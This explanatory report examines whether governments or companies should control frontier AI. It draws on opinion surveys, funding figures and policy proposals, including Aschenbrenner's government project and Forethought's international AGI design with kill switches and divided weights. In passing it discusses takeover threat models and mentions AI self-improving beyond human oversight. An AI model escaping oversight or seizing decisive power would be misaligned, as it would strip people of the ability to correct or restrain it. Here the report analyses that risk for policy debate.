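# Who Should Control Frontier AI: Public Fear of Its Use as a Weapon and the Case for State or Private Control

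## What frontier AI is, who owns it and what people fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract, plan a supply route or work through a mathematical proof, whereas older AI systems each did a single job, such as recognising faces. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and decide most of what happens to them. Whether this should continue has become a political question, largely because many people think the first builder of a powerful enough system could gain power over everyone else that nobody could take away.

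Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier companies expect superintelligence within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. Some researchers doubt it.

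Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Most leading American companies keep the file and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. When a company publishes the file, the model has "open weights". Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

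### Who builds the models

At the end of 2026 the leading builders of frontier AI are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta close to them, though the order depends on the measure. In the week to 22 November, Google held the first three places on Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, while Meta came fourth and Anthropic's newest model seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, but only 39 points behind first place. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Google's best model to Kimi K3 in about 56 comparisons out of 100. Votes measure what users like, which is a loose guide to what a model could do for an army. A newsletter comparison by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI identical scores for model ability and valued each company at about $1.2 trillion or more.

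Companies, rather than universities or public laboratories, now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### Who pays for them

This is unusual for a technology with so much bearing on national power. Segal names nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet as fields in which public money drove the discoveries. In the nuclear case, the state did almost everything. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946 for about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The government was also the customer, and in 1946 a new public body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) reports that leaders in Congress gave the project nearly unlimited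 funding in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it, which matters when people cite it as a model of public control.

With AI the money comes from the other side. Segal sets about $3.3 billion of US public spending on AI research in the 2025 fiscal year against more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The comparison flatters the private side a little, since the public figure leaves out defence. A broader count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes defence contracts and still finds only about $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. American private investment in 2025 alone was $285.9 billion. For scale, the whole Apollo programme, thirteen years of public money, cost about $309 billion in 2025 dollars according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

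*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, makes a more demanding comparison, between private AI spending and military research of every kind. It finds it plausible that private spending on developing advanced AI now exceeds the military research, development and testing budget of nearly every country. The Pentagon's, by far the largest, was about $140 billion in 2025. The paper acknowledges that its estimate is rough, because public figures seldom separate the cost of developing models from the cost of running them as products. Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion has the same problem, so it shouldn't be read as a research budget. Even after a large correction, though, it would still be far more than public AI spending.

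Private control of frontier AI partly reflects a shift in research funding that has little to do with AI. Federal funding of research and development fell from a peak of 1.86% of US economic output in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business funding rose from under 1% through the 1960s to 2.54%, according to official statistics in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). A government that wanted to build frontier AI itself would be going against this sixty-year trend. It would also need the companies' staff, who have the skill to build the models and most of the knowledge of the models' weaknesses.

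### Where the fear came from

People fear that a government or company will weaponise frontier AI, meaning use it for attack, coercion, mass surveillance or seizing political power, before any regulator can act. The technical form of this fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The term is usually taken to mean that rivals also cannot undo the advantage afterwards. An ordinary lead, such as a better fighter aircraft, falls well short because rivals can copy the aircraft or counter it.

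Early readers disagreed about who could hold such a thing. In an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant offered the atomic bomb as a close example, since the United States might have dominated the world had it attacked Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another was unconvinced, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace, who ran the group, argued that even if the country could have dominated, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking the world's resources unpunished. Both remarks concern the state's power over whoever builds the technology, which remains a recurring issue in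 the later argument about control.

In a lesson that opened the Russian school year in September 2017, Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russian know-how, as Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, though some outlets took his remark as a plan for conquest. Meyer linked the warning to Bostrom's worry that one project could get so far ahead of all others that its developers, or the AI itself, would hold enormous power. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes Putin's remark as the moment AI moved from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

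The idea spread quickly after that. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, according to *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), which favours the Apollo programme as a model instead. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, and the share from industry rose from 13% to 37%. That count covers every AI topic, so it is evidence of general attention to AI but only weak evidence of this fear.

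By 2026 the fear had spread far beyond specialist forums. Segal's essay warns that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or invent new weapons "to seize power". Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to AI, and in it he rejects "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Fried reads that line as a comment mainly on private companies.

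### Four powers that "control" runs together

People who argue about control of AI often mean different things by "control". The word can refer to at least four powers, and in 2026 a different party held an example of each.

Investors own the companies that build frontier AI. Ownership gives them a claim on a company's profits and, usually, a say in who runs it. Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, while OpenAI is still privately held.

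Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available. Companies normally have it, but the US government took it over for some weeks in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction weeks later, Fried writes, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the government access to future models before release. The government was able to do this under an export-control law, without any ownership stake.

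Control over how a model is used is a separate matter, and it depends on who has the weights. If the weights are open, anyone who downloads them can decide how to use the model. At least seven Chinese developers now make capable models, many of them free to download anywhere in the world, and a person who runs one at home can ignore the developer's rules on its use. If the company keeps the weights, it can negotiate with customers over how they use the model. In 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked to use the model for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

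The last power, which gets the least attention, is knowing how a company trained a model, what the model can do, and what the company has built but not released. Almost nobody except the company's own researchers knows this. Companies increasingly withhold training code and the size of their models and datasets, and Stanford HAI found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Fried reads an executive order of June 2026 as requiring American companies to give the federal government access to their newest models before the public gets them. That helps, though testing a finished model is narrower than watching its training.

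Separating these powers matters because a proposal can move one without moving the others. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its frontier work to government ownership or command, moves ownership and probably the other three powers. The June order moved only the power over release. Someone who wants "government control" because companies are secretive may really want the fourth power, which inspectors could have without the state owning any shares.

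### From one premise to three answers

Most positions in this debate start from the same premise, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI systems become able to do most AI research. Progress then speeds up because human researchers no longer limit it, and a small lead grows into one that competitors cannot close. The leader uses its advantage to develop weapons, cyberattacks and defences that can disable its opponents, possibly including their nuclear forces, with few resources. It can then stop every rival AI programme, by threat or by force, and keep its position.

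If all that is right, a time will come when elections, courts and competitors can no longer restrain whoever controls frontier AI, because they restrain a powerful institution only while they can still hurt it. People would therefore have to choose who controls it before then, and they choose largely according to whom they distrust most.

People who most fear an unelected company director controlling frontier AI, or a foreign dictatorship developing it first, will want the state in charge. The state at least has elections and a chain of command, and it already guards nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of a government-run project. Those who most fear a president who refuses to leave office will want the technology left with several competing companies that are still subject to the courts. They argue that a head of government already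 commands an army and a police force, and should not also be given a technology that could make their cooperation unnecessary.

Supporters of the third answer distrust both the state and private companies, and want to spread the models among individuals, mainly through open weights. They aim to prevent anyone from having a decisive advantage, whereas the other two answers choose who should hold it. Whether this works depends on timing, which supporters do not always address. If a lead of a few months can be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, then published copies of last year's model would protect nobody from a company that kept this year's to itself.

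Nationality also matters, because people in different countries have different governments in mind when they think of "the state". Americans who fear the Chinese government may accept control by their own government as the lesser danger. In China, Segal notes, the Communist Party already commands the country's technology firms. In June, a decision in Washington cut Europeans off from two leading models overnight, and a French government advisory council said this was the "kill switch" it had been warning about.

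All three answers also tacitly assume that somebody will be able to control the system. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with two others. Under the first, humans lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so who builds it matters much less than whether anyone does. Under the second, AI replaces a great deal of human work without giving any one actor the means to defeat the rest. Companies and governments could still abuse it badly, but rivals, voters and judges would have a second chance to stop them, so most of the urgency of deciding in advance who should control it would disappear.

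## What surveys show about public fear and trust

If people decide who should control frontier AI based on whom they distrust most, opinion surveys should show whether more people distrust the government or AI companies. They show this only partly, because the answer depends on the question. In February 2026 Americans sided with an AI company against the Pentagon, but in June they sided with the government against AI companies. They may have wanted the same thing both times.

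### A company against the Pentagon

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, commissioned the survey closest to this report's question. 1,976 American adults answered it online on 25 February 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's models. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% thought AI companies should be free to restrict the use of their technology, for instance by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access for national security. 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans sided with the companies.

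Trust in companies probably explains little of that 53%. The question named two uses of AI that the same respondents disliked anyway. Of those surveyed, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, and only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted, at 22%, and a quarter were unsure. Someone could easily support a company's refusal in order to stop autonomous weapons without wanting companies to have a general veto.

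Two-thirds of respondents agreed with the broader statement that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wants to use them differently. But Republican support was 65% for that statement and 43% when the stated alternative was full military access, so some of the agreement depended on the alternative offered.

Most respondents (56%) had also heard not much or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot". Yet 76% gave an opinion on penalising the company, with 47% calling it government overreach and 29% calling it necessary for national security. At least 32% of the sample therefore judged a dispute they had heard little or nothing about. Morning Consult's own version of the memo, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), has a title that fits the results better than ITIF's,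 since the largest majority in the survey (79%, and 81% in each party) wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

### Who would do it well, and who should decide

Surveys that compare trust in government and companies seem to contradict one another, and in some of them companies do slightly better. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February about their confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. More people doubted the government. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), from the AI governance organisation Fathom, had found a wider gap in companies' favour among 2,036 people the previous summer, although independent experts did better than both, with 56%.

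A June 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, points the other way. Asked whether big tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future, 52% chose tech and 47% government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the gap between two answers is about six points, so tech's five-point lead could be chance, but the 28-point shift in the gap since 2019 is too large to be. It is unclear how much of that shift AI caused, because the question covered technology companies of every kind. But AI companies attract the same suspicion. In a CBS News survey of 2,064 adults, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), big majorities thought these companies encourage people to use AI partly to gain more power for themselves.

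Other polls ask who should have authority over AI, and in these the government is clearly ahead. In one, 61% of voters chose a part of government to oversee AI, either the states (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes these voters as divided, with the technology industry narrowly first at 28%, but that ranking counts the three government options separately.

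In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which publishes polling on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether government or companies should lead on safety standards (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The same month, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when government and companies disagree about safety (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026).

| Survey | Question | Government | Companies |
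|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | Little or no confidence in them | 67% | 59% |
| Fathom, Aug–Sept 2025 | Trusted to govern AI | 35% | 50% |
| Fox News, June 2026 | Greater threat to the country's future | 47% | 52% |
| Balara, Dec 2025 | Should oversee AI | 61% (three bodies) | 28% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should have the final say on safety | 49% | 15% |

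Most of the disagreement disappears when questions about competence are separated from questions about authority. Americans rate companies a little higher than the government on whether they will do their job well, but they prefer the government by two to one or more when asked who should have the power to decide. These views are compatible, because someone can think the government is a poor regulator and still believe it should make the decision.

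The main evidence on the most advanced systems is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in late September and early October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Respondents were asked who should determine whether and how to develop "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and AI companies came fourth. Only the respondents who scored lowest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do put companies first.

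Many people don't want to choose between state and company control. In a Gallup survey that let respondents pick more than one answer, 54% wanted the government to write the rules for AI developers and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 16% wanted each company to write its own. For testing AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% each company. Results were similar in a May 2026 Fox News poll, where 54% gave the technology industry "a great deal of responsibility" for AI regulation and 51% gave it to the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). "Responsibility" is ambiguous here, since some voters may have meant that companies should behave well and others that they should be in charge.

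### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% answered too little and 8% too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) answered too little. In a second round that summer, reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% gave that answer, a rise well within sampling error. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of 1,397 adults surveyed in March thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier.

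In Gallup's survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The majority included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to win technological competition with China, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The question didn't specify which rules it meant or how much slower development would be, so it is hard to know how much delay these respondents would accept.

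Doubts about government are just as widespread. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% in the same poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

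Pew and Annenberg polled in the same weeks. If 67% of Americans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively and 65% thought it had regulated too little, at least 32% must have held both views. The true figure is probably a good deal higher.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Annenberg asked what the government should have done, while Pew in effect asked people to predict what it would do. Someone who has watched the government do very little could reasonably give both answers. CBS News also asked for a prediction, and two-thirds of respondents thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI.

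The word "government" also covers two roles. In questions about regulation, it means a body that restrains companies, but the government also buys AI and uses it on its own citizens. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, found that 81% of American voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters in the same survey disapproved of every government use of AI it covered.

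This also helps to reconcile the ITIF survey with Verasight's, since in both, more people sided with whoever wanted the tighter limit. In February the military wanted fewer restrictions than the company did, and the public backed the company. When Verasight polled on 18 and 19 June, the government was the one restricting a company, having ordered Anthropic six days earlier to cut off foreign users. In that survey, 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block an AI system that "is found to pose a risk".

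That reading is an inference from two surveys with different wording. The wording of Verasight's question about the final say doesn't explain the government's lead, because it gave a reason for trusting companies (they "understand the technology better than regulators") and none for trusting the government. A better test would describe a single use of AI and change only who objects to it. If the reading is right, much of the support for "government control" in these polls is support for a government veto over companies, and may not extend to a government that wanted to use frontier AI with fewer limits than the companies allow.

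### Whether distrust follows the party in power

Public confidence in the government to regulate AI depends considerably on which party holds the presidency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares survey results from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with results from February 2026, under Donald Trump. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%.

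Opinion on government power over companies follows a similar pattern. In the ITIF survey, 54% of Republicans supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government, compared with 28% of Democrats. Republicans have usually been warier than Democrats of federal power over business, and they seem unlikely to have given the same answer about a Democratic president.

But party loyalty explains only part of the distrust. More than half of Democrats already doubted the government on AI under a Democratic president, and 61% of Republicans doubted it under a Republican one. The change of president moved opinion by 9 points in one party and 20 in the other.

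Confidence in companies also shifted, which is surprising because elections don't change who runs them. The share of Democrats who doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65%, while the Republican share fell from 60% to 53%. Perhaps people now associate the AI industry with the administration. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an even broader reversal in confidence that AI itself will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The Rutgers sample of 5,154 came from an online panel that people choose to join, which makes it less reliable than Pew's, but both surveys found shifts in the same direction.

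The two parties have stayed closer on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. All this evidence covers a single change of president, so nobody can yet tell how much of the swing is about Trump in particular. Still, a fifth of one party changed its mind within two years, which makes public trust in whichever government is in power a risky basis for any long-term arrangement to control AI.

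### Public ownership

Far fewer polls cover nationalisation, and the best-known one concerns ownership of shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight polled two groups about the plan. Support was 69% in the group told that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64% in the group told that Sanders had. The five-point difference is about as large as chance could produce with some 840 people in each group.

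The question about companies handing over stock used the word "require", which is milder than "forced", the wording that The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) says would distort the answers. Its stronger objection is that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in its details. The question mentioned no cost, such as lost investment, and offered no "not sure" option. When Verasight included that option in its question about who should have the final say on safety, 35% chose it.

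Even taken at face value, 69% support for a public shareholding is weak evidence that people want the state to run AI. The plan would give the public half the value of the companies at a time when many people fear for their jobs. It does not specify who would direct the engineers or decide which models the army gets. Someone could want the dividend and still fear a president having direct control of the models.

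In a September 2026 poll of Democratic voters, far more supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it, according to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). The poll left out Republicans and independents, so it can't show what the country thinks. The article's author commissioned it and wants candidates to campaign for nationalisation. *Popularist Public Ownership* also notes that few polls ask voters directly about nationalising parts of the economy. There are many national figures on support for regulating AI, but no reliable one on support for full state control of frontier AI.

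### Opinion outside the United States

For people in most countries, the state that might control frontier AI is a foreign one. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). People tended to trust their own country most (Combs, *AI anxiety*, 2025). Among the big powers, median trust was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China (dev.ua, *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*). The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier AI, are thus trusted less to regulate it than the European Union is. The survey predates the June 2026 cut-off, which is unlikely to have raised trust in the United States.

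Many people also think China leads the United States in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that the consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and that a clear majority in 11 of them thought China was ahead. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was. American companies held the top places in most comparisons of models at the time.

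How much Americans seem to care about leading in AI depends partly on how survey results are presented. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Pew's survey, only 43% called it extremely or very important for the country to be the world leader, but another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. Almost the same opinions could therefore be reported as eagerness for the race or indifference to it.

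### Weapons, surveillance and one actor's dominance

Surveys show both general worry about AI and worry about its use as a weapon. In Verasight's survey, 51% were very concerned about large AI-aided cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure, and 48% about AI-aided biological or chemical weapons. Only 25% were very concerned about falling behind China. In the ITIF survey, 54% were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets without human involvement, and 53% about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. For all six dangers in that survey, the share who were very concerned fell between 53% and 56%, which suggests that many people were expressing the same general unease in each answer.

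Public support for AI surveillance depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Quinnipiac asked about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", 45% of Americans were in favour and 44% against. When ITIF asked whether "mass surveillance" was too dangerous or necessary for safety, 54% chose too dangerous and 30% chose necessary. Quinnipiac also found that 51% opposed using AI to select military targets and 36% favoured it, with the youngest adults opposed by 69% to 24%. Many people resist military AI, but a government that chose its words well could probably find considerable support for AI surveillance.

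The fear that one actor could use AI to dominate everyone else is narrower than the concerns above. Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to measuring it, with 65% of respondents saying that "concentration of power in whoever creates technology" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But between 61% and 66% said the same of each of the six risks listed, including human extinction, and respondents had just read a description with the sentence "critics warn of extreme risks". The worry was more common among people who knew more about current AI, rising from 48% of those with the least knowledge to 75% of those with the most, so ignorance alone doesn't explain it.

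Fathom asked about a weaker version of the fear and found that 71% supported guardrails to keep the power of AI from concentrating in large technology companies. More people supported guardrails for children's online safety (78%), and about as many favored economic support for people who lose their jobs to AI (72%).

Few people mention this fear when they describe AI in their own words. In the Fox News poll of June 2026, 3% of voters mentioned AI's potential for abuse when describing their feelings about it, 5% mentioned jobs, and 10% called it dangerous or said they were afraid. A short answer captures only what comes to mind first, so 3% certainly understates how many people would worry about abuse if they thought about it. For the same reason, 65% probably overstates how many already do.

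Most of the public also seems not to expect the sudden leap in capability that makes specialists' fear so urgent. Bryson Gillette told respondents in its questionnaire that many AI researchers expected AI to go from expert-level to superhuman in perhaps months or even weeks, but few respondents thought it would happen quickly.

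## The case for a government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner bases his case for a government-run project on a sudden leap in capability that few Americans expect. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he forecast superintelligence within a few years and argued that an army without it would stand little chance against one that had it. A company in San Francisco might then hold a stronger weapon than any state. He compared letting a company develop superintelligence to developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise".

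### A weapon no company should command

Aschenbrenner's main concern is the chain of command. A president answers to voters, Congress and the courts, and gives orders through armed forces with long practice in guarding dangerous weapons, whereas the head of a company answers to a board, which might be unable to restrain someone who controls superintelligence. He thinks it is more radical to give a few company directors military power and hope they turn out to be benevolent than to set up a government project, though many people see the government project as the radical option.

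Aschenbrenner also worries that a rival state will steal a model's weights. He thinks only a government can stop a determined foreign intelligence service, because only a government can vet staff thoroughly, house them in guarded buildings and imprison people who leak. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help. But the government could help without taking control of the companies. The Pentagon already imposes security rules on privately run arms makers, and it could do the same with AI companies.

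Aschenbrenner suggests that the government could run the project without owning the AI companies, through defence contracts or a joint venture with them and the firms that own the data centres. A few hundred core researchers would work at a secure site. He expected something like this by 2027 or 2028.

The argument from command supports government control more directly than the argument from theft does, but it depends on AI becoming a weapon that overwhelms all others. If AI is just a very good weapon, an AI company would resemble Lockheed Martin, which is privately owned and builds fighter aircraft, while the government decides where they fly.

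### Public ownership as a democratic cause

In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) reach a similar conclusion from nearly opposite beliefs about the technology. They call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful and anti-social". They doubt that the companies can ever make steady profits, because a frontier model is expensive to train, loses its value within months and closely resembles its competitors. Chinese and open-weight developers are a few months behind and give similar models away.

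Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the AI companies if investors conclude that the companies are worthless, because many people would still find the products useful. They would split each company between national laboratories, which would develop the models with oversight from Congress, and public utilities, which would run the computers. The public could then have open models without advertising, trained only on properly licensed data, and the country would stop paying for rival companies to train near-identical systems. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

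The plan depends on a financial collapse that has not happened. Also, if good models are free to download, the state would mainly gain staff from a takeover, yet Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let the dissatisfied leave. That might work after a crash that left few other employers, but it would work less well if Google, which can fund AI research from its advertising income, were still hiring.

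The journalist Spencer Ackerman combines the two arguments. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI "a weapon of mass destruction" that oligarchs should not control. Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout, so three days later he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and argues that the public, through its government, must have the final say over anything this dangerous. He is also alarmed that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but nationalisation would complete that process, and the law he wants to use gives its powers to the president.

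### A coalition instead of one government

None of these writers gives people outside the United States a reason to prefer the US government to a company. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a conditional argument that does address them. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines what would follow if the first project to build AGI set off a large intelligence explosion.

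By default, the governing board of the project that builds the first AGI would decide which goals and rules it follows. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, and so to a decisive strategic advantage, the board would in practice be a world government, even if nobody had planned it.

Forethought argues that in this case a government should lead the project, because company boards haven't been designed or tested to handle political power. A company's AI would probably obey the chief executive or, at best, a board that answers to the largest shareholders. Several democratic governments would be better than one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement should also be temporary, because people will design a better one once they have had time to think and advanced AI to help them.

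The note presents this as one consideration among many, and part of its reasoning counts against a government-run project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely builder to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can step in. Nobody has that power over a project run by the strongest state. Putting a government in charge would therefore make world domination more likely, though better governed if it happened.

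Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a detailed design modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites under a temporary agreement. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would ban large training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

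The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them but would need other members' support to pass them. In the draft treaty, the other eight founders hold 15% between them, which would bring the nine founders' total to 67%, just enough to pass a major decision.

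As a physical check, each founder would also have access to kill switches in the data centres and hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the kill switches. Dividing the weights would protect a stored copy better than a model in use, because a running model normally needs all its weights and half the computers would be on American soil.

The design's author still tentatively favours such a project but is more hesitant than when writing the proposal. One reason is that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone now seems more likely to be fairly mild. The other is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend.

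### Warnings from the companies

Much of the evidence for treating AI as a weapon comes from people who build it. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman unfairly reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. He hardly needs that reading to make his case, since the company's own staff talk about human extinction.

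David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, says Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic destroyed public trust by predicting enormous job losses (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public shareholding, he wrote, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." But he opposes nationalisation because he fears that a government-run AI would be used to watch citizens and enforce conformity.

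Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives for six months that the state was going to nationalise them. He thinks companies encourage the idea when they boast that AI let them lay off much of their workforce, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same week, Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, which is close to the premise of Aschenbrenner's argument. Anthropic asked Congress for more safeguards, but someone who believed the warning could reasonably want the government to do much more.

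Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such analogies "stupid" because a billion people own Nvidia's chips and he recommends them to his family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He was talking about export controls, and his point applies to a chip in a home computer but hardly to a model that needs many thousands of chips to train. Huang also has a financial interest, because Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts exports.

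Huang's criticism of the companies has become sharper. In March 2026, when asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he said "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By July he was telling policymakers that the frightening predictions were "science fiction" and that some companies hoped for regulation "to their advantage" (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026)). Self-interest may well explain some of the warnings, but it can't explain why a company would want the public to conclude that the state should take it over.

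### Shares without command

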